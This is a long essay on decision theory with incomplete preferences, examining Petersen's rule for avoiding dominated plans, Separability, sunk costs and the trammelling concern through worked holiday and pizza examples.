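| Rule | Rejects an option if | Complete ranking? | Unaffected by a common reward? | Backward induction works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Another is better on every function | No | Yes | Yes |
| E-admissibility | It is best on none of the functions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Γ-maximin | Another has a higher lowest expectation | Yes | No | No |
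| Interval dominance | Its highest expectation is below another's lowest | No | No | No |

None of the four is subtree perfect, but under maximality and E-admissibility a person can still find the acceptable paths by working backward. Huntley and Troffaes suspect that people seldom separate these two properties because the properties almost coincide for complete rankings. They write that subtree perfectness always fails once a rule allows indecision.

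So Petersen could not have avoided the objection by improving clause (a). Any rule must treat Ravi and Kay differently if it lets Ravi choose either option, lets Kay set out for the course and keeps her from ending up with five days.

### Is it a sunk cost?

A sunk cost is one that a person has already paid and can't recover. Someone who sits through a film she dislikes because she paid for the ticket is honouring a sunk cost, which economists usually regard as a mistake. Kay's case looks similar. She can't recover her sixth day at the beach, yet DSM requires her to stick with the course because of the days she gave up.

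The filmgoer, however, acts against her current preference to leave. Suppose Kay discovers after the swap that paint fumes give her headaches, and now prefers five days at the beach to the course. Clause (a) depends on her current preferences, so it rules out the course and she takes the five days. Someone honouring a sunk cost would take the course anyway. Petersen's theorems assume stable preferences, so they don't cover this case, but the rule's implication is clear.

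DSM and honouring sunk costs also differ in which past losses matter. If Kay had given up four days for the course instead of six, someone in her position who honours sunk costs would still feel bound by that loss. DSM would leave her as free as Ravi, because five days would have been permissible from the start. It constrains her only if she passed up something better than what she is about to take.

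People with preference gaps may also have good reasons for some behaviour that looks like a sunk-cost mistake. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) develops a rational analysis of decisions under incomplete preferences and applies it to several supposed anomalies, including the sunk cost effect. This weakens the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't establish that Kay has to keep the course.

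### The holiday puzzle

One way to keep both Separability and preference gaps is to say that Kay's first step was the mistake. If she knows that she might later take the five days, she can keep her six, as Gustafsson's principle of precaution requires. But this response works only because the souring tree contains a safe first step.

Hedden devised what Seamus Bradley calls the holiday puzzle. On Monday, you put $50 in one of two boxes. Box A contains tickets for a safari and box B tickets for a scuba holiday. On Tuesday, you choose a box. You have a preference gap between the two holidays, and adding $50 to either one doesn't make you prefer it to the other.

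If you put the money in box A, you choose on Tuesday between the safari with $50 and the scuba holiday without it. You have a preferential gap between these, so it seems you may take either. But if you take the scuba holiday, you end up worse off than if you had put the money in box B and then chosen the scuba holiday with $50. Putting the money in box B creates the same problem with the safari. Whatever you do on Monday, you can avoid a dominated plan only if something constrains your choice on Tuesday.

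Three claims are in conflict here:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- An option is permissible if you prefer no other available option to it.
- On Tuesday, it is impermissible to take the box without the money.

Bradley reads Hedden as giving up the claim about Tuesday, and Elga and Martin Peterson as giving up incomplete preferences. Bradley, like Petersen, gives up the claim that links preference to permission.

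He also explains how an agent's "avatars" can agree at one node and disagree at the next. Each avatar is one way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences to get a complete ranking. Kay's avatars are the functions in her set, which all give a day at the beach one point but disagree about the course. At the first node, they all rank six days above five. At the second node, the avatars that give the course fewer than 5 points favour five days over the course. But these avatars wanted her to keep her six days. They lost that dispute, so five days is now the best they can get.

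### Replies that reject the principle, and replies that keep it

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object to planning theories on the grounds that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil an old plan seems to defy the notion of preference. DSM escapes this objection because its clause (b) only breaks ties. DSM still violates Separability, which excludes any influence of lost options, even on ties. But rejecting Separability is easier to accept because following DSM never requires Kay to give up anything she prefers at the time.

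A defender can also say that the past matters because it shows which plan the agent is carrying out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's view that there is rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. On this view, someone who faces options with a gap between them will adopt a plan and keep to it, which avoids Abraham's mistake. This reply rejects Separability. It also has to fit DSM, which lets Kay change plans. Her past reveals a set of plans that she could sensibly have started, and none of them includes taking the five days.

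*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats a decision maker as a series of selves, one for each choice node. If the selves don't cooperate, each ignores everything outside its own subtree, so Separability holds. The paper looks for ways the selves can cooperate on an undominated strategy, and notes that any amount of cooperation violates Separability. It names psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem for resolute choice. Cooperation should be easier under DSM, because no later self has to give up something it prefers.

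Other replies keep Separability by holding that choosing changes the agent's preferences. On J. R. G. Williams's view, as Seamus Bradley describes it, making a choice removes every way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences on which that choice was not best. When Kay sets out for the course, she discards every function that gives it fewer than 6 points. All the remaining functions rank the course above five days, so she now prefers it. Ravi has made no such choice and keeps his gap. Kay and Ravi choose differently, but they no longer have the same preferences, so Separability holds and premise 1 fails.

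Bradley thinks this requires a single choice to change the agent's attitudes too much. He adds that such views never permit an option that is second best on every function. For example, in a choice between the beach holiday, the painting course and the combined trip, the trip is second best on both the family and painting functions. An agent that adopts a single function never takes it, but DSM permits it because neither alternative beats it on both functions.

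Bradley's own solution divides decisions into two layers. In *choosing*, preferences require an option that is strictly better than all others, permit one that is at least as good as all others, and forbid one if something better is available. When there is a gap between the best options, preferences don't settle the decision, and the agent has to *pick*. Bradley argues that some ways of picking are then more rational than others, although people usually regard picking, say, one of several identical soup cans as neither rational nor irrational. He favours picking in line with the commitments implicit in one's earlier choices. A person who put the money in box A on Monday is committed to taking that box, just as someone who accepts a claim is committed to its logical consequences, whether or not she has worked them out.

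Bradley compares this to a policy of regular exercise, which is worthwhile even though there is no strong reason to exercise on any particular Tuesday. His theory is compatible with Separability if the principle applies only to choosing. Someone like Hedden could object that this restriction concedes the main point, since Bradley still evaluates picking as more or less rational in light of the past.

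Even if Separability is true and Kay may take the five days, she may also keep the course, so Separability doesn't forbid her from always keeping it in such cases. The objection therefore applies to DSM as an account of what Kay is permitted to do, but not to the habit of choosing as DSM recommends. That habit is enough to keep her from ending up with a dominated outcome, but it doesn't make her opportunistic in Petersen's sense, because her preferences would still permit that outcome.

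In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth asked what preferences a DSM agent's behaviour reveals. He understood such an agent as choosing a plan at the start and then acting as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Someone who saw only Kay's refusal of the five days would conclude that she prefers the course. Petersen replied that choices rarely establish what an agent prefers, and that one that picks one of two options today might well pick the other next time.

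This answers the question for a fresh decision, such as Ravi's. But Kay will refuse the five days every time she reaches that node after giving up six, so repeating the same tree won't reveal her preferential gap between five days and the course. An observer would also have to see how she chooses when those are the only options she has ever had.

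## Gains the rule still lets an agent miss

When outcomes are certain, an agent that follows DSM is opportunistic, meaning it never ends up with a result if it strictly prefers the result of another plan in the same tree. But this standard counts only strict preferences, so Kay may turn down even a much improved offer if she still has a preference gap between it and her alternative. It also compares only plans in the tree, so a coin toss or a promise outside the tree doesn't affect what she may do.

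### Wide gaps

Suppose Kay has a place on the painting course, and a travel agent offers to swap it for a beach holiday. As before, her functions give a beach holiday one point per day and the course between 3 and 9 points. She has to accept a nine-day holiday, because no function ranks the course higher and all but one rank it lower. But she may accept or refuse a holiday of either four or eight days, so doubling the offer from four days to eight doesn't change what DSM permits.

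Her gap would be wider still if one of her utility functions gave no weight to painting and another gave none to beach holidays. No number of beach days would then require her to give up the course. DSM takes preferences as given and sets no limit on how wide a gap can be.

By her own preferences, Kay loses nothing when she refuses eight days. Her set of functions has no weights, so her sister would have to supply them to object that eight days beat the course over five sixths of the range from 3 to 9. The result would then depend on how her sister measures the course's value. If she gives equal weight to every value from three to nine days, the course is worth six days on average, and Kay should not swap it for five. If she instead gives equal weight to every fraction of a course that one day might be worth, from a ninth to a third, a day is worth two ninths of a course on average. The course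 is then worth four and a half days, and Kay should swap it for five.

Kay's choice is rational by a standard that the economist Charles Manski defends. He thinks that an agent should choose reasonably from the options it faces, and that any decision rule that respects weak and stochastic dominance counts as rational. To fault Kay, her sister would need some other reason, such as evidence that Kay would prefer the holiday if she thought about it properly. In that case, Kay didn't have a real gap in her preferences.

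Her sister has a better case if Kay makes two such choices. Suppose Kay can choose eight days or the course this year, and four days or the course next year, and the points from both years add up. If the course is worth b points, taking the course and then four days gives her b + 4 points, when eight days and then the course would have given her b + 8. She is four points worse off on every function, although neither choice went against her preferences.

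If Kay knows about both offers from the start, they belong to one tree, and DSM requires her to choose the course again next year once she has turned down eight days for it. If the second offer surprises her and she treats it as a separate problem, she may take the four days. An agent with a single function could not make this mistake even without foresight, because it would have to value the course at eight days or more this year and at four or less next year. For agents that discover new choices along the way, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* extends DSM to the enlarged tree. But this extension leaves out what would have followed the end points that the agent passed over, so Kay's result is never compared with eight days followed by the course. The course followed by four days is compared only with eight days alone and with the course in both years. She has a gap in both comparisons,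 so she may still take the four days.

### A compromise that a coin toss beats

Kay's combined trip, with a little beach time and a little painting, raises a different problem. Suppose again that her set contains one function that favours family time and one that favours painting. The table shows their values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, along with a weighted average that gives the family function weight w and the painting function weight 1 − w.

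| Option | Family function | Painting function | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach holiday | 1 | 0 | w |
| Painting course | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Combined trip | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin toss between the holiday and the course | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If Kay can choose only between the holiday, the course and the trip, DSM permits the trip, because neither alternative beats it on both functions. Yet the trip is not best under any weighting. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the holiday or the course always scores higher.

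The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, which permits an option only if it is best on at least one function in the set. Levi applied it to sets of probability functions, but it works the same way for functions that measure desirability. If Kay's set includes every weighting of her two functions, the trip is maximal but not E-admissible.

E-admissibility can permit more options when the set includes weightings of the two functions. A better trip, worth 0.6 on both functions, would not be best on either function alone, but it would be best when the two have roughly equal weight. DSM permits the same options either way, because it depends only on Kay's preferences between two prospects. Adding the weightings doesn't change those preferences, since whenever both original functions rank two prospects the same way, every weighting does too.

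The trip fails Levi's test because the coin toss is better on every function. If a lottery over the available options is better than an option on every function, it is also better on every weighting of the functions. The lottery's value on a weighting is an average of the values of its prizes, so at least one prize must be better than the option on that weighting. Conversely, if there are finitely many options and functions, an option that is best on no weighting is worse on every function than some lottery over the others.

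*Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* gives a similar example with three options and a set of probabilities. An even mixture of two of the options has an expected utility of 0.5 under every probability in the set, which is more than the third option has under any of them. The third option is therefore maximal only if the agent cannot choose the mixture. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) contrasts maximality and E-admissibility with a third rule, Γ-maximin. All three reject an option if a single alternative has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Their verdicts can differ on options, like Kay's trip, that are beaten only by a mixture.

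DSM also excludes the trip if Kay can choose the toss, for example by buying a ticket from the travel agent that commits him to toss a coin and book the holiday on heads or the course on tails.

The protection is weaker if Kay has to toss the coin herself and can still choose any of the three options afterwards. DSM forbids her to book the trip at once, because the plan "holiday if heads, course if tails" is better on both functions. But the plan "trip if heads, holiday if tails" is worth 0.7 on the family function and 0.2 on the painting function, and no other plan in this tree is at least as good on both. DSM therefore lets her take the trip after heads, and also after tails, since the plan "holiday if heads, trip if tails" is equally permissible. So she may end up with the trip whichever way the coin lands. Under E-admissibility she could never take it, because it isn't best on any weighting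 at any node.

Someone who accepts Negative Dominance would deny that the toss is better than the trip, and DSM would then permit the trip even with the ticket on sale. But *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that incomplete preferences over a sufficiently rich domain cannot satisfy both Negative Dominance and the independence axiom. Every ranking based on lotteries' average values under a set of functions satisfies independence, so anyone who defends the trip on these grounds has to give up Petersen's way of ranking lotteries.

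### The committee's contract

Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent with preference gaps misses gains even by its own standards. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they treat such an agent as a committee, like John and David having to share a pizza. Each member has complete preferences, and the committee prefers one option to another only if every member does.

| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
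|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David likes anchovy more than either and John likes it less than either, so their committee has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. The committee receives a few random offers to swap its current pizza for another and accepts only if both members prefer the new one.

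Before the offers begin, John and David can sign a contract. John promises not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Under this contract, they jointly rank all five toppings, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

A simplified case shows why both might sign. Suppose a fair coin determines their situation. After heads, they hold a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy. After tails, they hold an anchovy pizza and can swap it for pepperoni.

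| Plan | Heads | Tails | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Mushroom | Anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | Anchovy | Pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only after heads | Anchovy | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only after tails | Mushroom | Pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

They refuse both swaps with vetoes but accept both with the contract, which gives each of them half a point more on average. The chance of anchovy is still one half, and the other half is now pepperoni instead of mushroom.

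If the chance of tails were 80%, the contract would leave David worse off, because he would usually be giving up anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. David could agree to lose his veto with a probability of only one quarter. The chance of anchovy would then stay at 80%, as it was without the contract, and the remaining 20% would move from mushroom to pepperoni.

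Wentworth and Lorell's general argument has the same structure. They call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option, as Kay does with seven days, six days and the painting course. They argue that one can then always choose the two probabilities so that the third option comes up as often as before and some probability moves from the worse option to the better one. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, the options fall into groups that can be numbered from worst to best. The agent has no preference within a group and prefers every option in a higher group to every option in a lower one, so the numbers can be used as utilities. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

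They present this as the core of an idea, not a rigorous proof, and list several gaps. The members must agree on how likely the various offers are, they must succeed in striking a bargain, and the relevant trades must have some chance of coming up. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, the members gain nothing from the contract. Wentworth accepts that the committee would then be indifferent between its original preferences and a completed version.

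The argument also depends on how the committee ranks lotteries. After heads, it has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, and after tails it has none between anchovy and pepperoni, so the contract is better only as a lottery. This is a case of opaque sweetening. Those who accept Stochastic Dominance, as Francis and Gustafsson do, must count refusing both swaps as a missed gain. Petersen must too, because his way of ranking lotteries agrees with Stochastic Dominance here.

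### A commitment as one more plan

Petersen thinks Wentworth and Lorell go wrong by assuming a poor choice rule. Their agent looks one step ahead and gives up what it has only for something it strictly prefers, which is the policy that makes Kay miss the seventh day in the sweetening tree. Thornley's reply to *Why Not Subagents?* proposed a rule he called Caprice. Under this rule, an agent rejects a series of trades if another available series has a result at least as good on every function and better on at least one. It may choose freely among the rest. Thornley argued that such an agent would get the same improvement without the contract.

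In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth suggested that a single agent with preferential gaps would commit itself in advance, as a committee would by signing a contract, but said he had never worked through the math. Petersen replied that, according to his results, no other sequence of actions would predictably be better by the agent's own preferences. He asked for an example in which the agent itself, rather than its negotiating members, strictly prefers the commitment to what it would otherwise do under DSM.

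Petersen's answer works when outcomes are certain. If an agent can commit itself, making the commitment is one of its actions and has its own branch in the decision tree. Under DSM, the agent compares the plans on that branch with all the others and reaches an end point that is undominated in the whole tree, so no commitment could have led to something it strictly prefers.

The answer is less secure when chance events are involved, and the pizza example comes close to what Petersen asked for. Suppose a single agent has David's and John's utilities as its two utility functions. Before the coin toss, DSM rejects the plan of refusing both swaps, because accepting both is better on each function. But after heads, DSM lets the agent keep the mushroom pizza, because the plan "accept only after tails" is permissible. After tails, it lets the agent keep the anchovy pizza, because "accept only after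 heads" is also permissible. An agent that picks at random whenever it has a gap therefore averages 2.25 on David's function and 1.75 on John's, while accepting both swaps gives 2.5 and 2. Before the toss, this agent would strictly prefer to commit to accepting both.

This doesn't contradict Proposition 3, which concerns each continuation separately. Replacing maximality with E-admissibility would not remove the problem. Keeping mushroom is best if David's function has a weight of at most a third, and keeping anchovy is best if it has a weight of at least two thirds, so each choice would be permissible at its own node.

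A defender of DSM can make the agent resolute, so that it picks one of the three permissible plans before the toss and sticks to it. The contract would then not be better on both functions than any of those plans. Alternatively, if the agent expects to pick at random and can sign a contract, it can treat its later picks as chance events. Signing is then better on both functions than not signing, so clause (a) requires it to sign. In both cases the agent gets the gain under DSM, but only because it decides together what to do after heads and what to do after tails.

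Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that an agent with preferential gaps can have reason to commit itself before a chance event, but their conclusion about utility maximisation is only partly right. Each of the three permissible pizza plans fits a complete ranking of the toppings. For example, accepting only after heads fits an agent that ranks anchovy first, pepperoni second and mushroom third. Refusing both swaps fits no complete ranking that agrees with the committee's preferences, because it would place mushroom above anchovy and anchovy above pepperoni, and so mushroom above pepperoni. But the agent can follow any of the three plans, and nothing in this tree forces it to use the same ranking in an unrelated tree.

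Kay's combined trip also counts against their conclusion. If no coin toss is available, the trip is undominated, yet it maximises no weighting of her two functions. Kay has no preference between any two of the holiday, the course and the trip, so Wentworth and Lorell's method puts all three in one group, assigns them the same utility and does not detect the gain from the toss. But a committee with one member for each of her functions would vote unanimously for the toss over the trip.

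Agents with complete preferences can also gain from commitment. Wentworth and Lorell note that if many vegetarians want to trade sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, an agent can benefit from first trading down to mushroom. An agent with complete preferences that looks only one step ahead would refuse that first trade, so it would gain from committing to the plan.

Thornley adds that filling a gap doesn't always help an agent that can't look ahead. Suppose it faces one of two trees with equal probability. In the first, choosing B over A lets the agent take A+ later. In the second, choosing A over B lets it later take B+, an improved version of B. An agent that always chooses A misses A+ in the first tree, and one that always chooses B misses B+ in the second, so either has a 50% probability of a dominated result, the same as if it chose at random. If the first tree has a probability of 60%,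 always choosing B reduces the probability of a dominated result to 40%, but only foresight could reduce it further.

Wentworth answered that even an agent that plans ahead often doesn't know which trades it will be able to make. He suspects that small decision trees hide this because most trades implicitly have a probability of zero in them. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain later offer as a lottery and apply his rule to that. Petersen pointed out that his own results make no assumptions about the size or complexity of the tree. But in the pizza example, a single coin toss and one choice on each side are enough to make a commitment worthwhile, so the problem there doesn't depend on the tree's size.

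## Whether preference gaps survive repeated choice

DSM keeps Kay away from dominated plans partly by forbidding choices that her preferences alone would allow. After enough choices, or sufficiently varied ones, these restrictions might accumulate until an agent that follows DSM behaves like one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

Petersen and Wentworth use *trammelling* in different senses. Petersen means that repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options. Wentworth means that an agent's actual behaviour comes to fit a complete ranking, whatever it was permitted to do at the start. An agent that is permitted to set off in any of three directions, and then acts as a complete ranking would require, keeps its preference gaps by Petersen's definition but not by Wentworth's.

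Petersen distinguishes three states of knowledge. An agent may know its decision tree, assign probabilities to several possible trees, or be *unaware* of a continuation, meaning that it does not assign that continuation any probability. The second case reduces to a known tree with chance nodes. For known trees, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a conceptual argument that Petersen wrote with Eric Chen. The formal results concern unawareness.

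### When the agent knows the tree

Suppose Kay picks the painting course over six days at the beach, knowing that she may later exchange one for the other. Every plan leads to one of these two results, and both are strongly maximal, so DSM permits every plan, including picking the course and then switching to the beach.

The souring tree, where she is offered five days after the swap, is a harder case. Five complete rankings agree with her preferences, since the course can rank above both holidays, level with six days, between the two, level with five days, or below both. Once she has given up six days for the course, only the first two rankings fit that choice, and both put the course above five days. An observer can therefore predict that she will refuse to swap the course for five days, so her preference gap between them seems to have closed.

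Petersen and Chen reply that she has lost nothing by moving. Five days were already impermissible at the first node, because six days were available and better. They liken her to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that the other direction was ever impermissible or that the mule prefers what it is walking towards.

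The mule may face another choice after it arrives. If it foresaw that choice, the original tree included it. If it thought the choice merely possible, the tree had a chance node, and Petersen's Proposition 3 applies. Either way, the mule chose among whole plans at the start, and carrying out one of them removes none of the permissions it had then.

I think this is right about plans, but it makes the first node the standard of comparison. Kay may not take the five days, but Ravi may, because he never had six. Someone who considers only Kay's current options will say that her past has trammelled her. Petersen and Chen would answer that the restriction was there from the beginning.

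### Two choices and a final pair

A reader of the post asked for a decision tree in which no complete ranking could represent an agent with preference gaps. Petersen answered with a sequence of two choices. The agent first chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both items. It cares only about the final pair.

For Kay, A is six days at the beach, A+ is seven days, B is the painting course, and B+ is the course with free paints. As before, each beach day is worth one point, the course is worth b points, where b is between 3 and 9, and the free paints add half a point.

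| First choice | Second choice | Total points | Best if b is | Permissible at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six days | Seven days | 13 | Below 5.5 | Yes |
| Six days | Course | 6 + b | Never | No |
| Course with paints | Seven days | 7.5 + b | Between 5.5 and 7 | Yes |
| Course with paints | Course | 0.5 + 2b | Above 7 | Yes |

The second plan fails because the third also gives her one holiday and one course, and both are better versions.

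Suppose a complete ranking gives each item a value and adds the values up. It can permit all three of the other pairs only if their totals are equal. The first and third pairs both contain A+, so A and B+ must be equal in value. The third and fourth both contain B+, so A+ and B must also be equal. But B+ is better than B, and A+ is better than A, so B+ would have to be better than itself. With Kay's numbers, the course would have to be worth both 5.5 days and 7.

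The argument depends on the requirement that values add up. Without it, a ranking of the pairs as wholes could put the three permissible pairs level and the fourth below them, and so permit exactly what DSM permits. A ranking can also match DSM in any single tree if outcomes are certain and preferences are transitive. But one ranking of the items cannot always match it across several menus. From A, A+ and B, an agent with gaps may take A+ or B, and a complete ranking can match this by making A+ and B level. If the menu is then A+, B and B+, an agent following that ranking must take B+, while the agent with gaps may still take A+. The two-choice sequence shows the same failure within one tree, provided that an item counts for the same amount in every pair.

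The reader accepted that a model with gaps gives better predictions but questioned what else it was good for. If a complete ranking can explain any choice after the fact, one might as well build the agent with that ranking. The table partly supports this argument, since each permissible pair is the best one for some value of b. But an agent with b fixed at 6 would always take the course with paints and then seven days, whereas Kay may also choose two holidays or two courses. Whether that extra freedom is worth having depends on the agent's purpose.

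Her first choice also affects which options she has next. If she begins with the course with paints, she may take either option next. If she begins with six days, clause (a) of DSM still permits both seven days and the course, but clause (b) rules out the course because the pair of six days and the course was impermissible at the start.

### When a choice comes as a surprise

The argument about plans doesn't cover awareness growth, where the agent discovers that what seemed to be an end point is actually another choice. Kay can't have rejected a continuation at the start if it had never occurred to her.

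Sometimes awareness growth adds no new prospects. Suppose Kay takes the course instead of six days, thinking her choice is final, and then learns that she can still swap back. By Petersen's Proposition 7, in a tree without chance nodes, she remains free to choose among the options that were permissible at first, as long as the set of available prospects is fixed. The proof relies only on the fact that removing options never makes a permissible option impermissible. The proposition doesn't protect options that were impermissible at first, as five days would have been if the first menu had also included six.

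New prospects cause more trouble, though not all of it comes from preference gaps. In one version of the sweetening tree, Kay chooses six days instead of the course and only later learns that she could have exchanged the course for seven. She regrets her choice, but someone with complete preferences who was indifferent between six days and the course might regret it too. Petersen attributes the regret to unawareness.

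Petersen does blame the preferences in another case. Bradley's teacher ranks Ann above Dev and Dev above Eva but leaves Ann and Eva unranked. Believing that only Ann and Eva are eligible for the prize, she picks Eva, then learns that she can replace Eva with Dev. Neither Dev nor Eva is strongly maximal among the three, and she ranks Dev below Ann, whom she could have chosen at the start. With transitive preferences she would have ranked Ann above Eva and avoided the mistake, so Petersen assumes transitivity from this point on.

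He then extends the rule to *Global-DSM*, which joins the newly discovered tree to the old one at the point the agent has reached and treats the result as a single tree. Judging from his description and proofs, the extended rule permits a plan if (i) it is strongly maximal among the plans now available, and (ii) it is also strongly maximal in the joined tree, or no plan that meets (i) is. The agent therefore avoids an option if it could have had something better before, unless the same is true of every remaining option.

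This rule can trammel. Suppose Kay faces the four options from the two-choice sequence but ends up with only one of them. She chooses six days over the course with paints, believing she will have no further choice. The travel agent then offers to exchange her six days for either seven days or the plain course. She has a preference gap between these two, but the plain course is worse than the course with paints that she turned down, so Global-DSM requires her to take the seven days. If Ravi had simply been holding six days, he could take either. Petersen accepts that this kind of case is trammelling.

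If Kay had known about the exchange from the start, DSM would have restricted her in the same way at the second node, but Petersen would not call that trammelling. His reason is that she would have chosen freely at the outset between seven days and the course with paints. When the exchange is a surprise, she never makes that comparison. An observer at the second node would see the same refusal in both cases, so the difference lies in how she got there.

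The result changes if Kay keeps both items, as in Petersen's original sequence. Under Global-DSM, the surprise is attached only to the end point she reached, so the options compared are six days plus seven, six days plus the course, and just the course with paints. None of these beats six days plus the course on every function, so she may choose it, and her gap survives. She can then miss a gain, as she already could with surprise offers. She gets 6 + b points instead of 7.5 + b if the same second offer would have followed the other first choice. Petersen leaves such branches out because the agent can no longer reach them and because including them would sometimes leave the rule undefined.

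The result can change if Kay thinks the later offer is only possible. Suppose that in the souring tree, when she considers giving up six days for the course, she assigns probability q to a later offer of five days. If the course is worth b points, the plan of taking it and accepting the five days if they are offered is worth (1 − q)b + 5q points. On the function that values the course most, at 9 points, this is 9 − 4q. Keeping six days is at least as good as the plan on this function, and better on every other, only if q is at least 75%. Below that, the plan is permissible, and DSM lets her take the five days if the offer comes.

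So Kay must refuse the five days if she thought the offer likely, may accept them if she thought it unlikely, and must refuse them under Global-DSM if she never considered it. In Petersen's example, the agent reliably refuses the inferior option after a chance event because something better was available when it picked its plan. With a chance node, though, the rule forbids a plan only if the whole plan is worse than an available alternative, and a small probability of a bad outcome may not make it worse. The preference gap survives if Kay thought the offer unlikely, but she may then end up with five days after giving up six.

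### What the bound guarantees

For transitive preferences and trees without chance nodes, Proposition 8 gives a condition under which Global-DSM never trammels, however the tree grows. The agent stays free to choose any of the available prospects if it has gaps between all of them and there is no prospect, available or not, that it strictly prefers to any of them. Because of the gaps, they all pass condition (i). Condition (ii) could exclude one only if the agent preferred something else in the joined tree to it, which the second part of the condition rules out.

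The second half of the assumption is demanding because it covers every prospect the agent can rank, including ones nobody has offered. If every beach holiday could be a day longer, no holiday would meet it.

Proposition 9 gives a lower bound on how many prospects are safe in this way. Petersen divides the prospects into *comparability classes*. The agent can compare any two prospects in the same class and has a preference gap between any two from different classes. This division is possible only if comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The best prospect in a class meets the condition of Proposition 8, because anything better would be comparable with it and so in the same class. Hence at least as many prospects stay freely choosable as there are classes. By Corollary 2, whenever several of these class-best prospects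 are available, the agent has at least that many permissible options.

Petersen illustrates this with prospects that have two features, s and c. The agent can compare two prospects only if they have the same s, and then it prefers the one with more c. However many choices it faces, it may still choose any prospect with the most c for its value of s. The two-choice sequence has the same structure. Each of its four pairs contains zero, one or two courses, and the three permissible pairs are the best for each number of courses.

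Suppose instead that Kay's prospects are holidays of four to seven days, the plain course, and the course with paints. There are eight gaps between the holidays and the courses. The bound protects only the gap between seven days and the course with paints. For each of the other seven, some history of passed-up offers requires her to choose one side. For example, she must take the plain course over six days if she has turned down seven, and she must take seven days over the plain course if she has turned down the course with paints.

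The summary of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes the result differently, with the amount of completion "permanently bounded above by the number of mutually incomparable options". Read literally, this would allow more completion when there are more classes. The proof establishes a *lower* bound on how many options stay free, which rises with the number of classes, and it does not limit how many other gaps may close. The claim that some options always stay free is correct if there are at least two classes and each has a best member. With a single class, the result guarantees only that the agent may choose at least one option, which is no protection.

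The abstract of *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps* claims a limit on how far a complete ranking can rationalise the agent's behaviour. Here too the proof covers what the agent is permitted to do, and any one sequence of actual choices may still fit a complete ranking.

Kay's full preferences don't satisfy the comparability assumption. She prefers nine days to both the course and four days, but she has a preference gap between the course and four days. Many ordinary gaps are like this, since Gustafsson requires a gap to survive only some sourings. Proposition 9 fits an agent with gaps that no improvement can close. Proposition 8 doesn't need the assumption, but without it the proposition doesn't establish how many prospects are safe.

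Petersen did not analyse unforeseen trees with chance nodes, citing lack of time, and suspected that they would not change the main conclusions. There is some reason to doubt this. Comparability is transitive among holidays of four to seven days and the two courses, but not once we add a coin toss between seven days and the course. The toss is worth between 5 and 8 points, so Kay prefers it to four days. She also prefers six days to four days, but she has a gap between the toss and six days. The proof of Proposition 9 relies on counting classes of comparable options, so it doesn't carry over to such trees as it stands. Preference gaps may still survive in them.

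The results for surprises help with known trees. Petersen points out that whenever Global-DSM leaves a choice free after awareness growth, DSM leaves the corresponding choice free for an agent who knew the tree all along. Readers who distrust the argument about the mule can therefore rely on Propositions 8 and 9, though their guarantee is narrower.

### What the agent may do and what it does

Wentworth's main objection, in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, was that Petersen had removed the problem only by definition. If a DSM agent acts as though its preferences were complete from the moment it picks a plan, Wentworth did not see why it should matter that nobody can predict which complete preferences those will be. In his view, the rule moves all the trammelling to the first moment.

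This description is not accurate for every DSM agent. An agent that replans at each node may switch between permissible plans, and Kay still has a free choice after taking the course with paints. A resolute agent fits the description better. But the objection gets stronger as the number of foreseen choices grows. Suppose Kay knows that in each of the next four years she can choose between the course and a beach holiday, which will last four days in the first year, then five, six and seven. Points add up across the years.

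| Plan | Total points | Best if b is |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday every year | 22 | Below 4 |
| Course in year 1, then holidays | 18 + b | Between 4 and 5 |
| Course in years 1 and 2, then holidays | 13 + 2b | Between 5 and 6 |
| Course in years 1 to 3, then a holiday | 7 + 3b | Between 6 and 7 |
| Course every year | 4b | Above 7 |

There are sixteen plans, and DSM permits only these five. In any other plan, she takes a shorter holiday in one year and refuses a longer one in another, and she would do better to swap those two choices. In each permitted plan, she accepts only the holidays above some length, as though the course were worth a fixed number of days. With more years and smaller differences between the holidays, an observer could estimate that number more precisely.

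Both sides can cite this example. Kay had five permissible plans at the start, and no complete ranking that is additive over the years permits all five. Yet whichever plan she carries out, she behaves like someone with a complete ranking. If she did not foresee the later offers, Global-DSM would leave her more options, but she could miss the gains that foresight secures.

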